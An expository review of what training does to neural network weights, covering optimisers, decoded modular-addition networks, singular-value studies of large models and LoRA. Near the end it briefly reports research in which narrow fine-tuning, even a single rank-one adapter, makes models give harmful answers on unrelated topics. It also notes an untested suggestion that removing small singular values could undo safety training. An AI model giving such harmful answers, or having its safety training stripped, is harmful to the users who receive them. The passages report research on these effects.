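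The width theorem is consistent with Madhow and Wang's guarantee, because the guarantee's upper bound on the error rate grows with width. For a fixed number of examples, the bound exceeds 100 percent once the network is wide enough, so it rules nothing out. The depth results do seem to conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding that extra layers made guess-and-check worse on images. But the target in the depth theorem has rank one, and products of many random matrices tend to be close to rank one. An image classifier need not fit that tendency so well.

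### What guessing cannot test

Guess-and-check works only for tiny tasks. With two classes, a random function labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 tries on average. For 32 images it takes about 4.3 billion tries, and for 1,000 images about 10³⁰¹. Networks do not behave exactly like random functions, but Peleg and Hein had to stop at 32 images of digits or 24 photographs. For next-token prediction with 50,000 tokens, a random function would need about 10⁴⁷ tries to get ten tokens right. Large language models also do not fit their training text exactly, so "the weights that fit the data" has no clear meaning for them unless we choose a level of loss that counts as fitting.

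On larger tasks, Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with searches that do not use gradients. One of them, pattern search, changes a single weight at a time. With ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training images, the networks these searches found generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But a search that improves a network step by step does not sample evenly from the networks that fit the training data, and the researchers acknowledged that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

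Researchers can also keep the training method and change the architecture. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the main nonlinearities in small transformers with curves fitted to a particular task. They froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch in the ordinary way. On four-digit addition, the altered networks learned two to three times as fast. Most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many altered networks did worse than a standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better. The nonlinearities therefore affect which solutions training finds easily, even though they account for very little of the arithmetic.

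### Adam and Muon

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, is practical for networks of any size. Adam works on each weight separately. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient and of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small but steady gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients, then brings the nonzero singular values of the resulting matrix close to 1 while keeping its singular vectors.

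The difference is visible even in a single step. Suppose a matrix starts at zero, its target has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the loss is the squared error of its entries.

| Rule | Rows of the first step, up to scale | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Adam's step has rank one here because all the entries have the same sign. If the target had rows (10, 1) and (1, −0.1), its singular values would be about 10.1 and 0.2, but Adam's first step would have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose singular values are equal. Adam's effect on singular values depends on how the gradient is spread over individual weights, while Muon always evens them out.

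When the data allow several answers, the update rule can determine which one training finds. Take the rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) again, and train a single matrix from zero. Plain gradient descent and Adam both leave the missing entry at 0. Muon changes it, because evening out the singular values of each update affects the whole matrix. With very small steps and no averaging over past gradients, the missing entry stays equal to minus the top left entry throughout training, so it ends at −1. Both singular values of the finished matrix are then about 2.24, which makes it as far from rank one as a 2 by 2 matrix can be. The architecture and the data are the same in all three cases, so the equal singular values come from Muon.

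Muon can also reverse the order of learning. In the two-layer linear network with strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25, plain gradient descent from a small balanced start learned the strongest direction first. Under the same simplifications as before, Muon makes every direction in each of the two matrices grow at the same speed. A direction's strength in the product is then the square of the time, so the weakest direction is complete first, at a time of about 0.5, and the other two follow at about 1 and 2. Learning strong directions first therefore depends on plain gradient descent as well as on the stacked matrices.

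Other structure remains when the optimiser changes. For example, the small networks of Xu and colleagues also changed mainly in a few directions under Adam and Muon. This is possible under Muon because a direction that is completely absent from the gradient has a singular value of zero, and Muon leaves it at zero. The data, the architecture and the current weights determine which directions are in the gradient, and the optimiser controls how fast training moves along them. The small matrix examples do not predict the singular values of a trained transformer, because the gradient's directions keep changing as a transformer trains.

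Stopping training early can also add a preference for simplicity. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate such effects by finding a penalty that, when added to the loss, would make the finished weights a minimum. For example, if a weight with a target of 1 stops at 0.8, the loss ½(1 − w)² pulls it up with a strength of 0.2. A penalty of ½λw² pulls it down with a strength of 0.8λ, so the two balance at λ = 0.25. Stopping early has the same effect here as adding that penalty and training to the end. The researchers recovered the known penalty-like effect of early stopping in simple models, then applied the method to dropout, which switches off random units during training, in deep nonlinear networks. They caution that retraining with a penalty that closely matches the gradients may not reproduce the original network.

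## Small networks whose learned method has been worked out

Accuracy and singular values can show that two training methods find different weights, but they don't show what calculation the weights perform. For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out the calculation from the trained matrices. They chose tasks with few enough possible inputs to list them all, and a known right answer for each.

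### Addition modulo 113

The best-studied task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In addition modulo 113, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Addition modulo 2 is XOR, which no stack of matrices can compute.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-block transformer to add modulo 113. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has about 226,000 weights, with vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads, a feed-forward layer of 512 units and no normalisation. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using a version of Adam with weight decay, and tested it on the rest.

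The network fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 steps but did badly on the pairs it had not seen. After around 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding.

### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it places the number a on a circle at the angle w × a, where w is 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the coordinates of that point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums that differ by 113 land on the same point because their angles differ by a whole number of turns.

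The network gets the coordinates of the combined angle from two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its peak of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

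For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point for 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2.

The first and last steps multiply by matrices whose learned entries are cosines and sines. The middle step is nonlinear because it multiplies a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. The network does this multiplication partly in attention and partly in the feed-forward layer.

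With a modulus as large as 113, one frequency is not enough. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at k = 35. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 only about 1.4.

### Evidence that the network works this way

The trained matrices contain the waves that this method needs. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of them. The last two matrices act almost as a single matrix that maps the 512 feed-forward units to the 113 scores. Its rank could be as high as 113, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. So the structure claim holds for this matrix, and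 the researchers know what each direction stands for.

Five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the scores. Because a small remainder of variance can matter a lot, the stronger evidence comes from edits to the finished network:

| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the feed-forward activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
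| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Keeping only those ten directions improved the network's performance.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starts. All five networks used the same method, although the numbers in their matrices differed. Each new network used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks, and removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

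### What happens before the jump

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could check when the network began to use them during training. For the first 1,400 steps it memorised pairs without them. Over the next 8,000 steps it gradually came to depend on them, although its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, the loss on unseen pairs dropped, and accuracy on them jumped suddenly.

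The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. The delay also disappeared when there were enough training pairs. Grokking therefore depends on the penalty engineers add and how much data they hold back.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even earlier start in networks without attention. Their input weights form near-square waves, which switch between two levels, and the positions of these waves fit together as addition requires. This pattern largely persisted even when so many training labels were wrong that the networks never generalised. Idealised networks built from the extracted positions reached 95.8 percent accuracy, while the originals scored 0.40 percent. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens a method already present. But the researchers also built their knowledge of what the waves should look like into the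 idealised networks, so not all of that accuracy can be credited to the originals.

### Clock and pizza

The method of adding angles became known as the "clock". In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found another method in networks with nearly the same architecture. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the clock. Constant attention could not multiply the two inputs together, and the network that had it used a method the researchers called the "pizza".

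The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. For this it needs absolute values, which two ReLU units can supply, as in the small network that computed the difference between two numbers. The angle of the midpoint is half the combined angle, give or take half a turn, and absolute values can double it because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. The resulting score is approximately

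|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. The second factor is the clock's score.

| Sum modulo 5 | Method | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | Clock | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 3 + 4 | Pizza | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
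| 0 + 2 | Clock | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | Pizza | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

Both methods give the right answer here, but with the pizza method the right answer leads by much less for 0 + 2. If two inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so the pizza method fails.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting each network to one of its circles. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza network got 32.8 percent of all sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

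The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the pizza network's scores on a single circle. The clock formula, which describes that network incorrectly, still accounted for 75 percent, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that researchers have identified the right method.

As the proportions of ordinary and constant attention varied, networks switched fairly sharply between the two methods. Those with more ordinary attention used the clock, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to it. Changing the architecture therefore changed the method, while accuracy stayed perfect.

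Many networks used neither method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left analyzing these for later work.

### One description for both methods

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more general method. They relate it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

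A prime such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors this way. Instead, each unit responds to answers that are close together on its own circle. Answers that are neighbours on one circle are often far apart on another, so combining several circles identifies the right answer.

The number of circles can be small. The researchers proved that with a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies put the right answer ahead by more than a tenth of the maximum score at least half the time. With a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The exception was the simplest design, with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses every frequency.

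The proofs assume that each unit follows a single wave. McCracken and colleagues checked this assumption in networks with one to four layers. Their description covers more networks than the clock or pizza method does, but it is less specific. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which of the two methods it uses.

### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A network learns the table of all 14,400 combinations from part of it, such as the 40 percent used in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026). The network has seen every rearrangement in the remaining 8,640 pairs but not the pairs themselves,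 so it can get them right only by learning the rule.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks by matrix multiplication in a new sense. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a small matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. According to the proposal, the embedding looks up the matrices for a and b, and the feed-forward layer multiplies them. The network then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each possible answer c and adds up the diagonal entries, which gives the largest sum when c is correct. The clock is a special case in which the small matrices are rotations.

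For one important set of 4 by 4 matrices for S5, called the standard representation, the score is the number of objects that c puts in the same place as the right answer does, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, this representation and one that tracks only whether the number of swaps is odd or even explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Keeping only the part of the scores that these two representations explain lowered the loss by 70 percent. The embedding matrices could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, which is 16 for the entries of the 4 by 4 matrices and 1 for odd or even. Other networks learned other representations, and they differed in how many they learned and in what order. The researchers concluded that networks share a general method but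 not its details.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reached a different conclusion about networks trained under the same conditions. In its account, the units respond to whole cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, and the network never multiplies small matrices. One coset in S5, for example, contains the 24 rearrangements that put the fifth object in a given place. McCracken and colleagues think the paper refutes the earlier claim and is consistent with their own.

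Apart from a constant, the patterns "object i goes to place j" span the same 16 directions as the entries of the 4 by 4 matrices, so the rank of the embedding cannot show which of the two accounts is correct. The accounts differ over what the network does with these directions.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a third account and a stricter test. It uses the account to build an idealised network, calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. This proved a meaningful minimum accuracy for most of the trained networks. The paper found that gaps in the coset account prevented it from being turned into a similarly short proof.

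### Why training finds waves

None of this explains why gradient descent produces cosines. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives much of the answer for a two-layer network without attention. In the main experiment, the network had 512 hidden units and learned to add modulo 23. By the end of training, each unit's weights followed a single cosine, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies.

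A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that when these weights are small, the frequencies within a unit at first grow independently. Each grows faster the larger it already is, like the directions in a stack of matrices, and also when the waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are well aligned. One frequency soon outgrows the others, and the random starting weights determine which. The proofs cover early training in networks that use squaring instead of ReLU.

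No single unit gives a reliable answer, but the units' errors largely cancel when the network adds up their contributions. For an idealised network with squaring, He and colleagues derived an exact formula for each answer's score after this cancellation. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the right answer, 13, scores 10.5, up to a common factor. The answers 6 and 20, which are double the two inputs, score 4.75, and all others score −1. The formula therefore gives the most likely mistakes for any sum.

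He and colleagues also replaced ReLU in the trained network without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to 4.1 percent with no nonlinearity, about what guessing among 23 answers would give. ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the linear halves cancel across the units. The network needs a nonlinearity with the right symmetry, but not necessarily ReLU.

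*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises earlier theory for assuming from the outset that the weights are waves, which is part of what the theory should explain. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the training data, using the largest terms in the gradient. The task itself probably contributes a great deal to the late jump known as grokking, because work cited in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) also observed it on modular arithmetic in models that are not neural networks and do not learn by gradient methods.

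### Predicting mistakes and edits

Nanda and colleagues' network consists of about 226,000 numbers. Those numbers determine every answer, and a computer could use them to find every mistake by running all 12,769 sums. A reader could not tell from a printout of them that the network adds angles, or that removing ten particular directions would destroy its ability while removing everything else would improve it. A reader who knows the decoded method can work out such things by calculating a few cosines. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about training, where researchers can inspect every weight and gradient but complexity makes the process hard to understand.

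Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say a model gains "principled understanding" when it replaces memorised facts with a mechanism that connects them. The decoded networks are clear cases of this, whether or not "understanding" is the right word.

They are also unusually easy cases. Mathematicians already knew that waves suit modular addition, so the researchers knew what to look for and could check every possible input. Even so, 79 of the 512 feed-forward units in Nanda and colleagues' network did not closely follow a single frequency. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and the researchers wrote that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task. Llama 3.1 405B has about 1.8 million times as many weights as that network, and nobody has a complete list of right answers for the text it predicts.

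## What measurements of large trained models show

Researchers have not decoded any large language model as completely as the small networks that add modulo 113. Instead, they mostly measure a large model's matrices and activations, then remove or change a part and see which abilities get worse. These experiments test the structure claim, that after training a few directions account for nearly all of what a network computes. The claim holds much better for the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights than for the weights themselves.

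### Singular values before and after training

Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a matrix that has not been trained. Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and independent random entries with standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

σ√n × (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n × (1 + √(m/n))

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the range and distribution of the singular values of a large random matrix whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 1/64, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has singular values from about 0 to 2, and a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix has values from 0.5 to 1.5.

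Training can push some singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix. Adding a rank-one matrix of strength 10 to the random square matrix produces one singular value of about 10.1 and leaves the others between 0 and 2. At strength 0.5, the added matrix produces no outlier. Outliers are therefore good evidence that training has added structure to a matrix, but their absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

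*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this prediction with the matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, the query matrices had large outliers. The attention-output matrices, which mix the results of the attention heads, stayed much closer to the random prediction. The results also varied with depth in Pythia, where the value matrix of block 20 developed many more large singular values than that of block 2.

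The researchers then checked whether the outliers were related to the data. Each singular value has a corresponding input direction, and they compared these directions with the ones along which the activations vary most. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the dot product with the best-matching activation direction exceeded 0.5 for the outliers and was much lower for values inside the random range. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest of 768 dot products would be only about 0.12. In Pythia, matches for the largest singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps.

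Yunis tracked singular values throughout training in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. Effective rank, which falls as a few singular values come to dominate the rest, fell in nearly all the matrices, though by different amounts. Weight decay made it fall further, and networks trained on random labels ended with higher rank than networks trained on true ones. The fall in rank therefore depends on the data and weight decay as well as on gradient descent.

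Yunis's results only partly match the theory of stacked matrices. Large singular values grew disproportionately, as the theory predicts. But many of the proofs assume that the output directions of one matrix line up with the input directions of the next. Yunis found only weak alignment, which appeared early and then faded. In the transformer, alignment was most visible between the query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them.

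A matrix's effective rank can fall without the matrix becoming low-rank. Yunis removed the bottom half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, without retraining, and the loss stayed close to the original. Removing the top half did far more damage. However, even in a random square matrix, the top half of the singular values contributes 89 percent of the sum of squares, so the comparison would favour the top half even without any learned structure. Keeping half of the directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix also leaves 2,048 of them, so the resulting matrix is still far from low-rank.

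### A cut that improved test scores

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) tested a method they call LASER, which replaces one matrix at a time with a low-rank approximation. They tried different layers, matrix types and ranks. In the later feed-forward layers, they could often remove well over 90 percent of a matrix's directions, and accuracy on some tests improved without further training. The same cuts in early feed-forward layers hurt performance.

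| Test | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

For each model and test, the researchers searched for the best cut on 20 percent of the questions and reported its score on the rest. The scores therefore don't describe one improved model, and a cut chosen for one test may not help on another. On GPT-J's training text, the cuts made predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0.

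Accuracy also sometimes rose while the probability of the right answer fell. On the gender test, GPT-J's loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from 2.1 to 1.5 percent. Accuracy on this test depends only on which of the allowed answers gets the higher probability, so it can still rise if the wrong answer's probability falls more.

Sharma and colleagues examined the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER removed the weaker directions from its weights. Before the removal, the model had usually answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weaker directions, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for a person's mother tongue. Accuracy improved most on facts that were rare in the training text. The researchers suggest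 that the weaker directions hold conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a different explanation. On this account, the feed-forward layers supply words that are common in a given position whatever the sentence is about, such as "the" after "in", and weakening those layers lets the model answer from the context. The account fits the small rise in perplexity, because "the" is often the correct next word in ordinary text even when a test marks it wrong. If it is right, the removed directions help the model predict text and hurt performance only on certain tests.

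### Small singular values that matter

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups, from largest to smallest. They removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest values always raised perplexity a lot. In the query, key and value matrices, the rise shrank as the removed values got smaller. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle groups.

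The shape of the matrices helps explain this difference. A random square matrix has many singular values near zero, so its weakest directions contribute almost nothing even before training. In a random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest. Training can suppress an input direction in such a matrix by shrinking that direction's singular value. The small value then holds learned information, and setting it to zero changes the matrix again.

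Staats and colleagues found that small singular values mattered more after they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing the same tenth afterward reduced it sharply. They concluded that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values. They also suggested that removing these values could undo a model's safety training, but did not test that.

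A simpler explanation for part of this result is that a model fine-tuned after the cut can learn to compensate for the damage, as the models with replaced feed-forward layers did with further training, while a model cut after fine-tuning cannot. The experiment shows that the small values matter in the finished model, but not that fine-tuning needs them.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Sharma and colleagues cut one matrix, chosen by a search, in a model they did not fine-tune. Staats and colleagues cut every matrix of one type in Pythia and nearly every matrix in BERT. The large singular values mattered most in both studies, but neither study supports a general rule that the small ones are noise.

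An experiment on small image classifiers also shows that matrices that look random can matter. Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of one network at their random starting weights and trained the rest. This network reached 46 percent accuracy, against 53.5 percent for a fully trained one. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80 percent of their total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50 percent, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy. Its later layers had learned to rely on small details of the random matrices, so a matrix can be hard to compress even if it contains no learned structure.

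### Sorting weights by curvature

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each direction, but not how much the model's performance depends on that direction. The curvature of the loss comes closer to measuring this. At the end of training, the slope of the loss is roughly zero, so changing the weights by a small amount d in some direction raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × d². For a change of 0.1, a curvature of 10 gives a rise of 0.05, and a curvature of 0.1 gives a rise of 0.0005.

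Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to separate memorised text from more general abilities. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so its loss curves sharply in some direction, but that direction differs from passage to passage. Averaged over many texts, the loss should therefore look flatter in directions that serve memorisation than in directions that many texts share. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

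Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical because it involves every pair of weights, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back over about 20 million tokens. From these they found the main input directions and the main output directions, each with a strength. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction is one component of the matrix, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two strengths.

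For example, if the input strengths are 9 and 1 and the output strengths are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. Keeping at least 95 percent of the total of 50 requires the first three. Unlike a cut based on singular values, this need not lower the matrix's rank, since a 2 by 2 matrix can lose one of its four components and still have rank two.

Merullo and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They kept 60 percent of the curvature in two feed-forward matrices in each of three blocks. To measure memorisation, they gave the model the start of a passage it could recite and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

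| Change to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Removing low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Removing small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Masking weights chosen with memorised examples | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Plain singular values worked about as well as curvature here, so the edit's success is not strong evidence that curvature is the right way to divide up the weights. The evidence for curvature was stronger in other models. In the 1B version of OLMo-2, 27.7 percent of the quotes survived the curvature edit and 39.6 percent survived the singular-value edit. In an image classifier trained with wrong labels on a tenth of its images, both edits reduced recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The classifier then gave the true label for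 66.5 percent of the mislabeled images after the curvature edit and 58.9 percent after the singular-value edit.

The curvature edit affected some of the language model's abilities much more than others:

| Type of task | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
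| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

Part of the explanation may be that some tasks are more sensitive to damage than others. If an edited model chose each token correctly 93 percent of the time, it would recite 48 tokens without a mistake only 3 percent of the time. A small error is less likely to change the answer to a multiple-choice question. This cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also changed by different amounts within MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while the computer science score went from 26.1 to 26.3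 percent.

Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether arithmetic got worse because the model had memorised sums or because it calculates with directions that few other tasks use. Either way, the abilities that declined depended on components with little influence on the average text. A compressed version of the weights that keeps only widely shared structure would lose those abilities.

### Do separately trained models share the same directions?

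*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) argues for a stronger form of the structure claim, that models with the same architecture tend to use the same few directions in each layer, even when they are trained on different tasks. Its analysis covers more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers, 177 versions of GPT-2, 50 versions of Llama 3 8B and 500 small add-ons for Mistral 7B.

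For each layer, the method stacks the matching matrices from all the models, subtracts an average and finds the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. Any model can then be approximated by its coefficients along those directions. To test this approximation, the researchers rebuilt models from the shared directions and measured their accuracy.

| Models rebuilt | Original accuracy | Accuracy after rebuilding |
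|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, familiar tasks | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers, new tasks | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch, new tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

The vision transformers needed only 16 directions in each layer except the first and last, but their error rate on new tasks rose from 8.7 to 12.2 percent, an increase of 40 percent. In another experiment, the researchers kept the shared directions fixed and trained only about 10,000 coefficients for each new task, instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy on a set of flower photographs was 90.1 percent, compared with 98.8 percent with full training, which means about eight times as many errors.

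A shared starting point could explain much of the similarity. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share most of their weights, and the 50 Llama models were all fine-tuned. The team collected its vision transformers from a public website without filtering them, and some may also share a starting point. The nine ResNet-50 classifiers are a better test because each was trained separately from scratch. But nine is a small sample, and it scored very low on the team's own measure of whether a collection is suitable.

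Kaushik and colleagues also offer a theorem on how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. It doesn't show that the subspace is small, and they state that it doesn't prove universality. They leave separating the effects of architecture, data and starting weights to future work. So far, the evidence better supports shared directions among related models than a universal set for each architecture.

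### Low-rank changes to a full-rank matrix

The 500 add-ons for Mistral 7B came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 entries. With rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.8 percent as many as W has. With rank one, it adjusts 8,192.

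Engineers choose the low rank of B × A in advance, and experiments show that such a limited change is often enough. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers and not just to attention. It fell behind when the data contained more information than the added matrices could hold. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank one. Schulman's explanation is that the reward for each answer carries very little information, so there is little to store.

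Models fine-tuned by different methods can score equally well on a task and still have different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2024), Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often adds strong new singular directions that barely resemble any in the original weight matrix, while full fine-tuning rarely does. They linked these new directions to greater forgetting of what the model had learned before.

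A rank-one change can alter a model's general behavior. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, showed that training a single rank-one adapter on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, can produce the same effect.

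A few thousand numbers cannot contain everything such a model says on politics, money or relationships, so the original weights must supply most of it. The adapter changes which parts of that material the model uses. Switching between the two kinds of behaviour is simple, but the computation that produces both is as complicated as before.

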